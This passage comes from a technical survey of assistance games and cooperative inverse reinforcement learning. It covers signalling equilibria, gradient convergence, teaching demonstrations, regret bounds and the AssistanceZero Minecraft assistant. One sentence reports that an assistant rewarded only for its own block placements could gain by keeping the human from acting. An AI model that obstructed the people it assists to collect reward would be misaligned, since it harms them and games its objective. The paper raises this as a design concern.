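If the human always sends a, then p₁ = p₂ = 1, u = 0, and the team earns 1/2. The slope of J is 0.1 + v/2 in p₁ and 0.1 − v/2 in p₂. When v is between −0.2 and 0.2, both slopes are positive, but neither probability can rise above 1. The robot's slopes are both zero because it never receives b, so its reply to b has no effect. Neither player can therefore improve on 1/2 by following its gradient.

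Nearby starting points also lead there. If p₁ = 0.95, p₂ = 0.90 and v = 0.05 at the start and the step size is 0.5, both probabilities reach 1 within four steps, while v rises only to 0.13. The human stops using b before the robot has learned to interpret it. A human who begins with p₁ = p₂ = 1/2 sends b often enough for a code to develop, and if the robot starts at v = 0.1, the pair reaches 0.9.

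The robot could escape the trap without losing reward by always answering b with action 2 and still choosing at random after a. Then v would be 0.5, and the human would gain by sending b whenever θ is 2. But the robot gains nothing from changing its reply to b until the human sends b, and the human loses reward by sending b until the robot changes its reply. The suboptimal equilibrium of the office game, in which the robot would misread a signal that the expert never sends, has the same structure.

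### What convergence theorems guarantee

Most theorems about independent gradient learners concern Markov potential games. In these games, when one player alone changes policy, a single function called the potential changes by the amount that player gains. Games with a shared reward are a special case, with J as the potential. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, prove that independent policy gradients in these games reach an approximate equilibrium, where no player can gain more than ε by changing policy alone, in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε.

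*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) shows that, with exact gradients, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of states times the sum of the players' numbers of actions, divided by ε², where ε is the target accuracy. If one planner controlled both players and treated each pair of actions as a single action, the product would replace the sum, giving 400 instead of 40 for two players with 20 actions each. But the planner would reach the global optimum, while independent learners are guaranteed only an equilibrium. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε² to 1/ε, assuming exact evaluation of every policy.

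These rates don't help when there is a penalty for sending message b, because the pair worth 1/2 is an exact equilibrium and ε is already zero there. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that strict equilibria, where any change by one player lowers that player's reward, are local maxima of the potential, and that fully mixed equilibria, where every action has positive probability, are saddle points. This matches the message game without the penalty, where the two codes are strict and the centre is fully mixed. With the penalty, the pair worth 1/2 is neither strict nor fully mixed, since the human never sends b but the robot may still randomise.

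The same theorems assume that all players see the whole state, but the robot in a CIRL game cannot see θ. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of having two learners from the effect of hidden information. In its first example, nothing is hidden. Two agents each choose a or b, and earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and 0 otherwise. If they choose a with probabilities p and q, gradient ascent lowers both probabilities whenever both are below 1/3, and the agents settle on b. With small steps, they settle on b from every start with p + q below 2/3, and these make up two ninths of all possible starts.

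In the second example, one agent chooses left or right without seeing which of three positions the system is in, and earns a reward in two of them. When it chooses each action with probability 1/2, the gradient is zero and the average reward is 2/3. Choosing left a quarter of the time would raise the average to 10/13, so the stationary point is not an equilibrium. It is in fact the agent's worst policy, because changing the probability in either direction increases the reward. A CIRL robot that acts only on the current state and forgets the human's earlier actions has a similar limitation, which planners avoid by using the robot's belief.

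Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards random choices. If the bonus is strong enough, the combined objective has a single peak, and gradient ascent converges to it from any starting point. This would not help a team that needs a code. In the free message game, let the bonus be ι times the average entropy of each player's choices. For ι above 1/2, the only peak is u = v = 0, where both players choose at random and the team earns 1/2. The two codes are mirror images, so a single peak must lie midway between them. At ι = 0.2, there are again two peaks, close to the two perfect codes, where the team earns about 0.99, but the convergence guarantee no longer holds.

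### Optimism and anticipation

Learners with shared rewards also tend to choose safe equilibria over ones with higher rewards. If one option gives a high reward only when the partner cooperates precisely, and another gives a moderate reward whatever the partner does, a learner with an unreliable partner will prefer the second. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* reports that independent learners that explore converge to such "risk-dominant" equilibria under a wide range of conditions. In a gridworld test in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two agents should move to (2, 2) as fast as possible, but ordinary learners mostly stay at (4, 4), where a partner's mistakes do less harm. Learners that give more weight to good outcomes reach (2, 2) more reliably.

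Optimism works when the agents only need to trust each other to choose the right action, but it can fail when one has to inform the other. Suppose the human in the game with the charge assumes that the robot will always reply correctly. The human then values message a at 1 and message b at 0.8, whatever θ is, and so always sends a. No single reply to a is correct for both values of θ, but the human overlooks this by being optimistic about each value separately.

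Learners can also anticipate each other's next step. In *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each agent computes its update against the policy its partner is about to adopt. This helps two agents trying to meet, because each would otherwise head for where the other was going before the update. In the message game, one level of anticipation changes the factor for u − v from 1 − η to 1 − η + η², so players who start with equal and opposite leanings still end at 1/2. Anticipation doesn't help with the trap either, because neither player there is about to change.

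Play also converges in CIRL games where each player sees only part of what happens, provided that the robot uses Thompson sampling and two assumptions hold. In Thompson sampling, the robot draws one hypothesis at random from its belief and acts optimally for that hypothesis. The first assumption is that the human eventually acts almost optimally in every environment from a very broad class. The second is that whenever the robot keeps misjudging how much reward its policies bring, the human loses reward by not teaching it better. Both players then come within ε of a best response with probability approaching one. The second assumption is harder to satisfy, because it requires that the human can teach the robot and that the robot has time to change. The result does not establish whether the equilibrium is a good one.

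### Teaching a robot that expects an expert

A person who knows how the robot learns can do better than follow a gradient. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran one turn of alternating best responses, starting from an expert demonstrator and a robot that uses IRL. They approximated the human's best response to this robot and called it an instructive demonstration.

Their algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with θ as the weights. The robot then matches the feature totals it saw, so the human should show it the right ones. The human chooses the path τ that maximises

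φ(τ) · θ − c ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) lists the feature totals along the path, φ_θ lists the totals that the robot would expect to see from someone with parameter θ, and c sets the importance of teaching. The ideal penalty would be the reward that the robot later loses through its mistaken estimate. Because this is expensive to compute, the squared distance takes its place.

For example, suppose each step at place X gives a reward of 1 and each step at place Y gives 0.8, and the robot expects a person with these preferences to spend 6 of 10 steps at X and 4 at Y. An expert who spends all 10 steps at X gets a reward of 10, but these step counts are at a squared distance of 32 from the ones the robot expects. Spending 6 steps at X and 4 at Y gives a reward of 9.2 (ignoring travel) with no penalty, so it is the better demonstration whenever the penalty weight c is above 0.025.

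The experiment used a grid with several landmarks. The robot didn't know their values, which could be positive or negative. The human started in the middle of the map and steered for the first half of the game. The robot then started from a random position and acted alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 reward parameters at random for each version of the game, one with 3 features and one with 10, and tested expert and instructive demonstrations on the same parameters. In an example run, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed, which taught the robot where the maximum was but little else. The instructive path visited both areas of high reward.

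Instructive demonstrations gave better results on all three measures: the reward lost through the robot's errors, the difference between the behaviour implied by the true and inferred rewards, and the distance between the two reward functions. The advantage on the last two measures was larger with 3 features than with 10, probably because fewer numbers are easier to convey through a short path. The humans were simulated and knew exactly which algorithm the robot used, so the experiment shows what good teaching could achieve, not how people teach.

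A second experiment varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. Expecting perfect behaviour also limits what it learns, because many values of θ have the same optimal path, so the human can't show which one is correct. The robot lost least when it expected a moderately imperfect human, because it could then learn about θ from a path's small departures from the optimum.

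### Letting the robot commit first

The robot can also arrange the situation so that the human's ordinary behaviour is informative. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a game in which the robot announces its policy at the start of each episode and the human responds with their own policy. Both try to maximise the same reward, which the robot never observes. The paper's example, like BISIRL's, is a maze in which the robot opens the doors, so choosing a robot policy amounts to designing a maze.

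Once the robot has seen the human's response, it can rule out every reward function r under which another response would have been better. For every state s and every human action b, the true reward must satisfy

Σ [T(s′ | s, πᴿ, πᴴ) − T(s′ | s, πᴿ, b)] V(s′) ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and V is the value of the two policies under r. With both policies known, V is linear in r, so each inequality is linear too. These are the inequalities of convex IRL, but every episode adds a new set because the robot has changed the human's environment.

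Suppose the human can walk to one of three places, X, Y or Z, and the robot opens two doors at a time. If the human chooses Z over Y and Y over X, the robot knows the order of the three rewards. To learn how much the rewards differ, it can offer a gamble. On a scale where X is worth 0 and Z is worth 1, Y is worth at least 0.7 if the human prefers it to a door that leads to Z with probability 0.7 and otherwise to X. If the human prefers the gamble when that probability is raised to 0.8, Y is worth at most 0.8. In a fixed maze with only the doors to X and Y open, no number of demonstrations would reveal anything about Z.

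Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the robot can create any transition rule for the human, there is always a single robot policy for which the human's optimal response identifies the reward up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. The robot can't choose this policy without knowing the reward, but it can test any guess about the reward in one episode. They acknowledge that this much control over the environment is a very strong assumption.

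In every episode, their algorithm uses a linear program with a randomly drawn objective to pick a reward that satisfies all the inequalities so far. It computes the optimal pair of policies for that reward, commits to the robot's policy and records the human's response. If the human responds optimally and wrong rewards can eventually be detected from the responses, the average loss per episode tends to zero.

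They tested the algorithm in randomly generated problems with 200 states and in a 7 × 7 maze with three rewards, where the robot could unlock two of the four surrounding doors at each step. Within a few episodes, the loss fell well below that of a standard IRL method that had seen only the response to the first policy. In a harder test, the human made mistakes and the robot saw single paths instead of whole policies. A Bayesian version of the method learned much more from paths in new mazes than standard Bayesian IRL did from the same number of paths in one maze. This comparison is fairer because both learners received the same amount of data. Both tests used simulated humans, and the averages cover only five and ten runs.

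Commitment also removes the traps in the message game. If the robot announces v = 1, the human's best response is the matching code, with or without the charge for b. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that, in general, when the players share a reward, either one would choose the optimal equilibrium if they committed first and the other responded optimally. The robot still has to know which policy to commit to, and the human has to see and understand it. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the human makes mistakes, there may be no robot policy that is best from every starting state, so ordinary dynamic programming no longer works.

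Their human also differs from the human in an optimal CIRL pair by maximising reward only in the current episode, and so would never take a longer path to show the robot what matters for the next one.

### One round of reasoning about each other

Lazarski and Fisac, in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games in which a single round of best responses is enough to reach the optimal pair. Where *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* looked for a fixed point of mutual interpretation, they stop after four levels:

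- H0 is a human who acts as if alone, like an expert demonstrator.
- R1 is a robot that interprets the human as H0.
- H2 is a human who anticipates R1's reply.
- R3 is a robot that interprets the human as H2.

Only R3 acts in the real world. It works out the other three levels in advance.

In the example building task, two blocks are already stacked, and the human and then the robot each add one more, either at the side or on top. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. The robot initially believes that the human wants the wide shape with probability b.

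H0 has only one good move for the wide shape, which is the side. For the tall shape both moves are equally good, so H0 picks each half of the time. When R1 sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape becomes

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

At b = 1/2 the formula gives 2/3, the same belief the robot reached in the sandwich-and-soup game after seeing an expert start with bread. Lazarski and Fisac call the formula an inference ceiling because it assumes a perfectly rational human, so better behaviour by the human cannot raise the belief further.

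R1 should add its block at the side only if its belief in the wide shape is above 1/2, which requires b above 1/3. Suppose b is 0.2 and the human wants the wide shape. If the human places a block at the side, R1's belief rises only to 1/3, and it puts its own block on top. If the human places a block on top, R1 concludes that the shape is tall and adds one at the side. The team builds the tall shape whichever move the human makes.

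The next level breaks this deadlock because H2 expects R1 to make occasional mistakes, which follow the same exponential rule as those of the noisy humans in earlier models. For b = 0.2, R1's replies and the resulting values for the human are as follows.

| Human's block | R1 replies at the side | R1 replies on top | Value if wide | Value if tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 34% | 66% | 0.68 | 1.32 |
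| Top | 88% | 12% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

H2 therefore chooses the side for the wide shape and the top for the tall one. R3 accounts for this, so it can infer the goal from where the human puts the block. In both cases, R3 puts its own block at the side and the team earns the full reward of 2.

Without the noise, R1 would always answer a side block with a top block and a top block with a side block. The human would then earn 0 for the wide shape and 2 for the tall one whichever move they made, so H2 would have no reason to choose different moves for the two shapes. Exact best responses can get stuck at this tie, as they did in the message game.

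Lazarski and Fisac prove that the R3–H2 pair is optimal, in the limit of perfect rationality, if the game is "action-separable". This requires that H2's best actions for different goals never overlap, and that each of these actions, followed by the right reply, earns as much as the team could earn if the robot knew θ from the start (the full-information value). The human's action then reveals the goal, and the team earns the full-information value, which no pair of policies can exceed. Once the full-information problem has been solved, their algorithm checks both conditions in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

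The sandwich-and-soup game meets the conditions, but most of the other games do not. In the office game, the human loses some reward by signalling. With six recipes and three actions per player, at least two recipes must share an action. The method can develop a slight difference between actions into a code, but the free message game has no difference to start from. H0 has no preference between the messages, so R1 learns nothing from them, and H2 has no preference either.

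The block-building results are calculated beliefs, not trials with people. For a range of priors, R1's belief levels off at the ceiling as the human becomes more rational, while R3's approaches certainty. How rational the human must be depends heavily on the prior. With b = 0.2 and the noise level used in the table, R3's belief in the wide shape passes 1/2 once the human's rationality parameter β is about 3. With b = 0.01, a side block hardly changes R1's behaviour, so for the tall shape H2 prefers the top by only 0.017. The human would then need a β of about 270, and so would have to notice and act on a difference of less than 1 per cent of the reward at stake.

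## Which algorithms are guaranteed to come close to the best pair?

One round of mutual reasoning is guaranteed to find the optimal pair only in action-separable games, and players who keep adapting to each other can stop at a poor equilibrium. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for every game in which the human moves once and the robot replies once. If such a game repeats for long enough, a human and a robot who learn separately can earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best pair of policies would have earned.

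### A new θ in every round

The players repeat the game T times. In each round the human sees a new θ and acts, the robot sees the action and replies, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The sandwich-and-soup game has this form if the human may want a different dish each time. The θs can follow any sequence that doesn't depend on what the players do.

After the round, the robot learns only the reward for the reply it gave. The human also knows θ, so they can work out what any other pair of actions would have earned.

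Assistance regret compares the players' total reward with that of the best fixed policy pair in hindsight:

R = α × max over (πᴴ, πᴿ) of Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σₜ rₜ

Here rₜ is the players' reward in round t, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the benchmark. Suppose θ is 1 in 600 rounds of the message game and 2 in the other 400. With a perfect code, the players would have earned 1,000. If the robot ignores the messages and always picks action 1, they earn 600, so the regret is 400 at α = 1 and 32 at α = 1 − 1/e. If regret grows more slowly than T, the players' average shortfall per round from the discounted benchmark tends to zero.

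### The robot's policy as a menu

A game with ten values of θ and five actions for each player has 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, policy pairs. A planner can ignore most of them because, once the robot's replies are fixed, finding the human's best action for each θ is easy, as in the modified Bellman update. The planner then only has to search the 5⁵ = 3,125 robot policies. But that number grows exponentially with the number of human actions, and with 20 human actions and five robot actions it would be about 95 trillion.

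Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore describe a robot policy as a set S of pairs (aᴴ, aᴿ), with one pair for each human action. The set works like a menu. Each pair tells the human what the robot will do in reply to an action, and the human picks the best pair for the current θ:

V_θ(S) = max over (aᴴ, aᴿ) in S of r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

For example, suppose the human brings the robot either a cup or a flask, and the robot fills it with tea or coffee. In 49 per cent of rounds the human wants tea and will drink it only from a cup. In the other 51 per cent the human wants coffee and accepts either container. The reward is 1 if the human gets a suitable drink and 0 otherwise. The best menu is tea in cups and coffee in flasks, which always earns a reward of 1.

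Adding a pair to a menu is worth less when the menu is already long. "Coffee in flasks" raises the value of an empty menu from 0 to 0.51, but it adds nothing to a menu that already has coffee in cups, because everyone who wants coffee can already get it. A function with this property is submodular. Formally, if the set S′ is part of the set S, and x is in neither, then

f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≤ f(S′ ∪ {x}) − f(S′)

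V_θ is submodular for every θ, because a new pair helps only by the amount it beats the best pair already on the menu, and that best pair is at least as good when the menu has more pairs added to it. The sum of V_θ over all rounds is therefore submodular too.

A menu may contain only one pair for each human action, so the allowed sets form a partition matroid, in which the possible elements fall into separate groups and an allowed set takes at most a fixed number from each. Finding the best policy pair is now the standard problem of maximising a submodular function over a partition matroid.

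### Filling cups before flasks

A greedy planner chooses its reply to one human action at a time, always picking the reply that adds the most value. If it starts with cups, it chooses coffee, which is worth 0.51, over tea, which is worth 0.49. Its choice for flasks then adds nothing, because people who want tea won't drink from flasks. The resulting menu is worth 0.51, compared with 1 for the best menu.

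This example adapts one about advertisements from Golovin, Krause and Streeter (2014), *Online Submodular Maximization under a Matroid Constraint with Application to Learning Assignments*. They also restate the known result that a greedy choice of this kind always earns at least half of the optimum. Starting with flasks would have worked here, but a planner generally doesn't know which order is good.

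They build up the replies in small portions of probability. In the drinks example, the planner alternates between the two containers, each time adding a portion to the reply that currently raises the menu's value most. It starts with coffee in both. Once flasks have about a 4 per cent chance of coffee, another portion of coffee in cups adds less than a portion of tea, so the planner gives cups tea from then on. Cups end up with tea 96 per cent of the time, and the menu is worth 0.98. For any submodular function that is monotone, meaning that it never falls when the set grows, this method guarantees a fraction of the optimum as close as desired to 1 − 1/e.

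### Where the factor comes from

For the repeated game, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a related method from *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization* (Si Salem, Özcan and colleagues, 2023). This method also works with probabilities, but it replaces the value of a menu with a function that is easier to maximise.

If every reward is 0 or 1, V_θ is 1 when the menu contains at least one good pair for θ. The easier function adds up the probabilities of all the good pairs and caps the sum at 1. Other rewards need several such terms. For instance, if three pairs are worth 1, 0.6 and 0.2, V_θ is 0.4 for having the best pair on the menu, plus 0.4 for having at least one of the best two, plus 0.2 for having any of the three. The capped sums are concave, so gradient steps cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not the global one. After each round the planner takes a gradient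 step for the latest θ, then draws a menu from the probabilities.

The message game shows how much the draw can reduce the value. Suppose each reply to each message has probability 1/2. For θ = 1, the good pairs are "action 1 after a" and "action 1 after b", and their probabilities add up to 1. The same holds for θ = 2, so the easier function reaches its full value of 1. If the planner draws the two replies independently, they differ half of the time and form a perfect code, worth 1. Otherwise they are the same and the menu is worth 1/2, so the average value is 3/4.

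With k messages, k values of θ and equal probabilities for all replies, the chance that at least one message gets the right reply for a given θ is

1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ

This is 75 per cent for two messages, 67 per cent for five and 65 per cent for ten, and it approaches 1 − 1/e as k grows. Uniform probabilities are the worst case, so a planner that draws each reply independently always keeps at least this share. The easier function is never below a menu's true value, so its maximum is at least as high as the best menu's value. A planner that comes close to the maximum therefore gets at least 1 − 1/e of the best pair's reward.

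### Toolboxes and the limit for efficient algorithms

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can do better in general by turning a well-known covering problem into an assistance game. Suppose the human needs one of six tools, and the robot can fetch one of three toolboxes. Box A holds tools 1, 2, 3 and 4, box B holds 1, 2 and 5, and box C holds 3, 4 and 6. The human can send one of two messages, which affect the reward only through the robot's reply, so the robot's strategy can use only two of the boxes. Box A is the largest, but A and either other box cover only five tools, whereas B and C cover all six.

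The maximum coverage problem is to choose k sets that together cover as many elements as possible. It is NP-hard to distinguish instances where some k sets cover every element from instances where no k sets cover more than a fraction slightly above 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent). An algorithm that always found a policy pair worth, for example, 70 per cent of the best one could tell these instances apart.

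A randomised argument extends the hardness result from planning to learning. Suppose an efficient pair of learners achieved a better factor than 1 − 1/e, with regret that grows at most polynomially with the size of the game and at most as T^(1 − c) for some constant c > 0. A test for the covering problem could then run the learners on the toolbox game with randomly drawn tools for a polynomial number of rounds, calculate the value of every policy pair they used, and answer "yes" if any value is high enough. If k boxes cover everything, at least one pair reaches that value with some constant probability. If no k boxes do, no pair can reach it, so the test never gives a false "yes". This would put the covering problem in RP, the class of problems with fast randomised tests that can err only by giving a false "no". Since the covering problem is NP-hard, RP would equal NP, which few computer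 scientists expect.

The difficulty in the hard games comes from deciding which few replies the robot should have available. The messages carry no penalty, so the human doesn't have to choose between signalling and useful work. The difficulty also depends on there being many messages. With five human actions and five robot actions, a planner can check all 3,125 menus and needs no discount.

### How much is 63 per cent?

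The method may do far better in practice than its guarantee. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues report no experiments, but Si Salem and colleagues tested the underlying method on five other problems, and in each its reward was well above 63 per cent of an upper bound on the optimum. In one of them, forming teams under the same kind of constraint, it reached 99 per cent of the bound, compared with 60 per cent for choosing at random. On film ratings, it did worse than the online version of the small-portions method.

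The random choice shows that the guarantee may require little. In the office game, even an expert demonstration not designed to teach the robot achieves 99.6 per cent of the optimum.

A guaranteed fraction of the optimum also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. In the message game with a penalty of 0.2 for sending message b, the human and the robot can get stuck at a pair worth 0.5, only 56 per cent of the best pair's 0.9. The theorem does not apply here, because it allows no negative rewards and a wrong reply to b gives −0.2. Adding 0.2 to every reward makes the theorem apply and raises the two values to 0.7 and 1.1. The poor pair is then worth 63.6 per cent of the optimum, which just satisfies the guarantee, but the sharper factor of 3/4 for two messages rules it out.

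### Two learners and one imaginary planner

So far a single planner has chosen both policies. The human and the robot can't run the planner together, because the robot never sees θ. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the human simulate it. At the start of each round, the human feeds all the past θs to the planner's algorithm, which returns a policy for each player. The human follows their policy, and the robot has to discover its own from the rewards it receives.

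A good planner is not enough to guarantee coming close to the best pair. In the message game, "a stands for 1" and "b stands for 1" are equally good, so a planner that alternated between them would have no regret of its own. But the robot would fail, because the human would switch codes each time the robot learned one.

The robot's performance therefore has to be measured against a moving target. Tracking regret is the difference between what the robot earned and what it could have earned with the best sequence of policies that stays constant within each of p segments. If the planner switches policies at most S times with probability 1 − δ, then up to a constant in the number of segments

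assistance regret ≤ planner's regret + robot's tracking regret over S segments + δT

The proof adds and subtracts the reward that the planner's pair would have earned. The difference between this reward and the discounted benchmark is the planner's regret. The rest is the reward lost because the robot's replies differ from the planner's. The human's policy and the planner's robot policy both stay fixed between switches, so tracking regret bounds this loss. The last term covers the unlikely runs with too many switches.

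The planner needs two changes to keep switches rare. Its optimiser must draw new probabilities only occasionally, and it must make the random draw for the menu once, before the first round, and reuse it. If the planner repeated that draw each round, it could hold the probabilities at 1/2 in the message game and still produce a new code every round. With both changes, the number of switches grows roughly as √T.

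The robot runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action. When the human brings a cup, for example, only the algorithm for cups chooses the drink and learns from the reward. Each algorithm keeps a little weight on every reply, including ones that have done badly, so it can change quickly when the human's policy does. Its tracking regret over p segments is roughly of order √(Tp). With about √T segments this gives

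√(T × √T) = T^(3/4)

which is the growth rate of the whole team's regret, apart from logarithms. Regret per round falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

### A code for announcing a new policy

Most of this regret arises because the robot has to relearn its replies after every switch. It would learn them much faster if the human could tell it the new policy, and the human can do this through their actions if the players agree on a code in advance.

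Before the first round, the human and the robot receive the same random string of human actions. Whenever the planner switches, the human ignores θ for a while, plays the string, then spells out the robot's new policy. With five actions each and a million rounds, the string is 18 actions long and the policy takes another five, each giving the robot's reply to one human action. The robot looks for the string in the human's recent actions, reads the five actions that follow, and adopts the policy they describe.

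The string must be random so that it is unlikely to appear in normal play. The θs are already fixed when the players receive it, and the planner's choices don't depend on it. Any given run of 18 ordinary actions therefore matches it with probability 5⁻¹⁸, so the chance of a false alarm in a million rounds is less than one in a million.

Each switch now loses at most 23 rounds of reward, and total regret grows as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The table gives the regret bounds for M_H human actions and M_R robot actions, without constants or logarithmic factors. The last column shows how many rounds it takes for each of these bounds to fall to 0.1 per round when the human and robot have five actions each.

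| Who learns | Bound on regret | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| One planner for both players | M_H √T | 2,500 |
| One planner that rarely switches | M_H M_R √T | 62,500 |
| Human and robot with a shared code | (M_H M_R + M_H √(M_H M_R)) √T | 250,000 |
| Human and robot without a code | M_H^(5/4) M_R^(3/4) T^(3/4) + M_H M_R √T | 4 billion |

These are worst-case bounds, and the omitted factors would raise all four numbers. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the dependence on the numbers of actions may be loose. They also leave open whether two learners can reach √T without agreeing on anything beforehand.

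They call the √T rate optimal, apart from logarithms, because of a game in which the human has only one action and the robot must guess the outcome of a slightly biased coin. No robot can detect a small enough bias in time, so its regret is at least of order √T. This argument uses the full benchmark, with α = 1. The same game gives no such bound against the discounted benchmark, because random guesses succeed half of the time, which is already more than 63 per cent of the optimum, or about 0.32.

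Communication can also help learners who have no planner to simulate. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026), each player tries strategies at random and broadcasts a single bit to show whether it is content with the result. The probability that a player signals contentment depends on its payoff, and is set so that all players jointly endorse the best joint strategy most often. The players don't need a shared code for policies, but they must come across the best combination. In the game with 30 billion pairs, drawing policies uniformly would produce that combination about once in 30 billion tries.

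### If θ depends on earlier rounds

All these guarantees fail if θ can respond to the players' past behaviour. One example is a version of the message game with three values of θ, three robot actions and still only two messages. In hindsight, some fixed code always succeeds in at least two thirds of the rounds, because it can leave out the rarest θ.

An adversary who knows the players' algorithms and everything they have done can always choose the next θ so that they succeed at most half of the time. If the players succeed more than half of the time on both θ = 1 and θ = 2, the robot must answer one of the two messages with action 1 more than half of the time and the other with action 2 more than half of the time. When θ = 3, the robot therefore gives the right answer less than half of the time, whichever message the human sends. Against this adversary, the players lose at least 2/3 − 1/2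 = 1/6 of a point per round, so their regret grows in proportion to T.

The 63 per cent benchmark for this game is only 0.42, which the players could still reach. With four messages and five values of θ, the benchmark is 0.506, but the adversary can still limit the players to 0.5.

The argument relies on the players randomising independently. If they shared a new coin toss each round, hidden from the adversary, they could choose together which θ to leave out and would succeed two thirds of the time on every θ.

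A real person's wishes depend on what has already happened, even though the person isn't trying to make the robot fail. Someone who has just received coffee may want milk next, but might have wanted lemon if the robot had brought tea. The theorems don't cover sequences of wishes like this.

### What the model leaves out

Only the players' knowledge carries over from one round to the next. But in most of the cooking games of Malik and colleagues, an ingredient added now affects what the players can make several steps later. Treating a whole sequence of moves as a single action would fit such games into the model, but the number of actions would then grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

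If θ stayed the same, as it does in the 2016 definition, the best fixed policy pair would repeat one pair of actions, and the human would have nothing new to signal. Because θ changes in the repeated game, the human and robot have to develop a common language for changing requests. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) describes an earlier result for constant preferences, in which the human suggests one of several options in each round and the robot picks one. If the human suggests the best option more often than any other, a robot that always follows the most frequent suggestion has finite total regret, however long the game lasts. For an ordinary learner that tries the options for itself, regret grows with the logarithm of T.

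Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' robot also needs to see its reward after every round, unlike the robot in the 2016 definition. Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026) show in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* that a helper can sometimes do without this feedback. Their helper sees only the other agent's actions, never the cost that both want to minimise, and still converges to optimal behaviour. They assume that the cost changes smoothly and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared slope to be at least a constant times the gap between the cost and its minimum. This condition makes every stationary point a global optimum, so the message game violates it, because its stationary point at u = v = 0 is not optimal.

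The full algorithm demands even more of the human, who must know the reward function, remember every past θ, run an optimisation algorithm and follow its output even when another action looks better. A computer could do this work, but someone would have to tell it θ in every round, and they could usually tell the robot instead. The algorithm therefore suits two machines with a narrow communication channel between them better than it suits a person and a robot.

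The robot's half is easier to use with people. It needs only the robot's own actions and the rewards the robot receives, and its tracking guarantee doesn't require the human to simulate a planner. If a person follows habits that seldom change, the robot's average reward approaches that of a best response to those habits.

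## How far do the methods scale, and do they help real people?

If designers have a good model of how people behave, they can compute the robot's best response before it works with anyone. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, did this for a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values of θ, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20. The 16 people who then tested the assistant needed fewer actions with its help than without it.

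### A house that only the human can see

The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and each contains one of ten block types, including air. The reward parameter θ is a complete house, and only the human sees its blueprint. At each of up to 1,500 steps, both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Because placing a block means choosing a location and a type, each player has over 20,000 actions, although most are impossible at any given moment.

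The reward depends on how many blocks the players still have to place or break to finish the house. An action that reduces this number by one earns 1, and an action that increases it by one loses 1. The houses come from a collection that volunteers built in Minecraft, and Laidlaw and colleagues set some aside for testing.

Exact planning is impossible at this size. Even the modified Bellman update, which finds the human's best action for each θ separately, would have to do so 10⁴⁰⁰ times. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore fix the human's policy and optimise only the assistant's. Shah, Freire and colleagues showed in 2020 that this turns the game into a POMDP with one decision-maker, an *assistance POMDP*. Its hidden state is (s, θ), and its observations are the human's action and the next state. They have the probability

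P(s′, aᴴ | s, θ, aᴿ) = πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the robot's future plans, so the circular dependence between values and interpretations disappears. Shah and colleagues argue that the robot should plan against a realistic model of the human. In an optimal pair of policies, by contrast, the robot's policy may rely on a code that no real person has agreed to use. The human in an assistance POMDP can still react to the robot, for example by undoing its mistakes, but does so according to a fixed rule.

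### Why PPO learned to do almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that adjusts a policy by trial and error without planning ahead. The assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the target design, but it learned to build almost nothing when the design was hidden.

The reward function explains much of this. If a block is correct with probability p, placing it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only if p is above 1/2. An untrained assistant is almost always wrong. Doing nothing earns 0, so PPO learns to stop building before it learns to recognise what the human is building. The signal is also noisy, because the shared reward includes the effects of the human's actions.

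Laidlaw and colleagues tried more than 20 variants. In some, the assistant earned reward only for its own actions, which makes the signal clearer but changes the problem. They point out that such an assistant could gain by keeping the human from acting so that it can place the blocks itself. The best variant also had an extra training term for placing correct blocks, and it built 7.2 per cent of the house. When they added a term for predicting the house, this fell to 2.8 per cent, so training a network to predict the goal is not enough if the policy makes poor use of the prediction.

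### Prediction and search

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero's search needs to know the result of every move. An assistant doesn't know what the human will do next or how much reward an action will earn, so the new network has to predict both. It reads the history h of the game and has four outputs:

- a probability for each assistant action, which guides the search;
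- an estimate of the total future reward;
- a probability for each block type at each location of the finished house;
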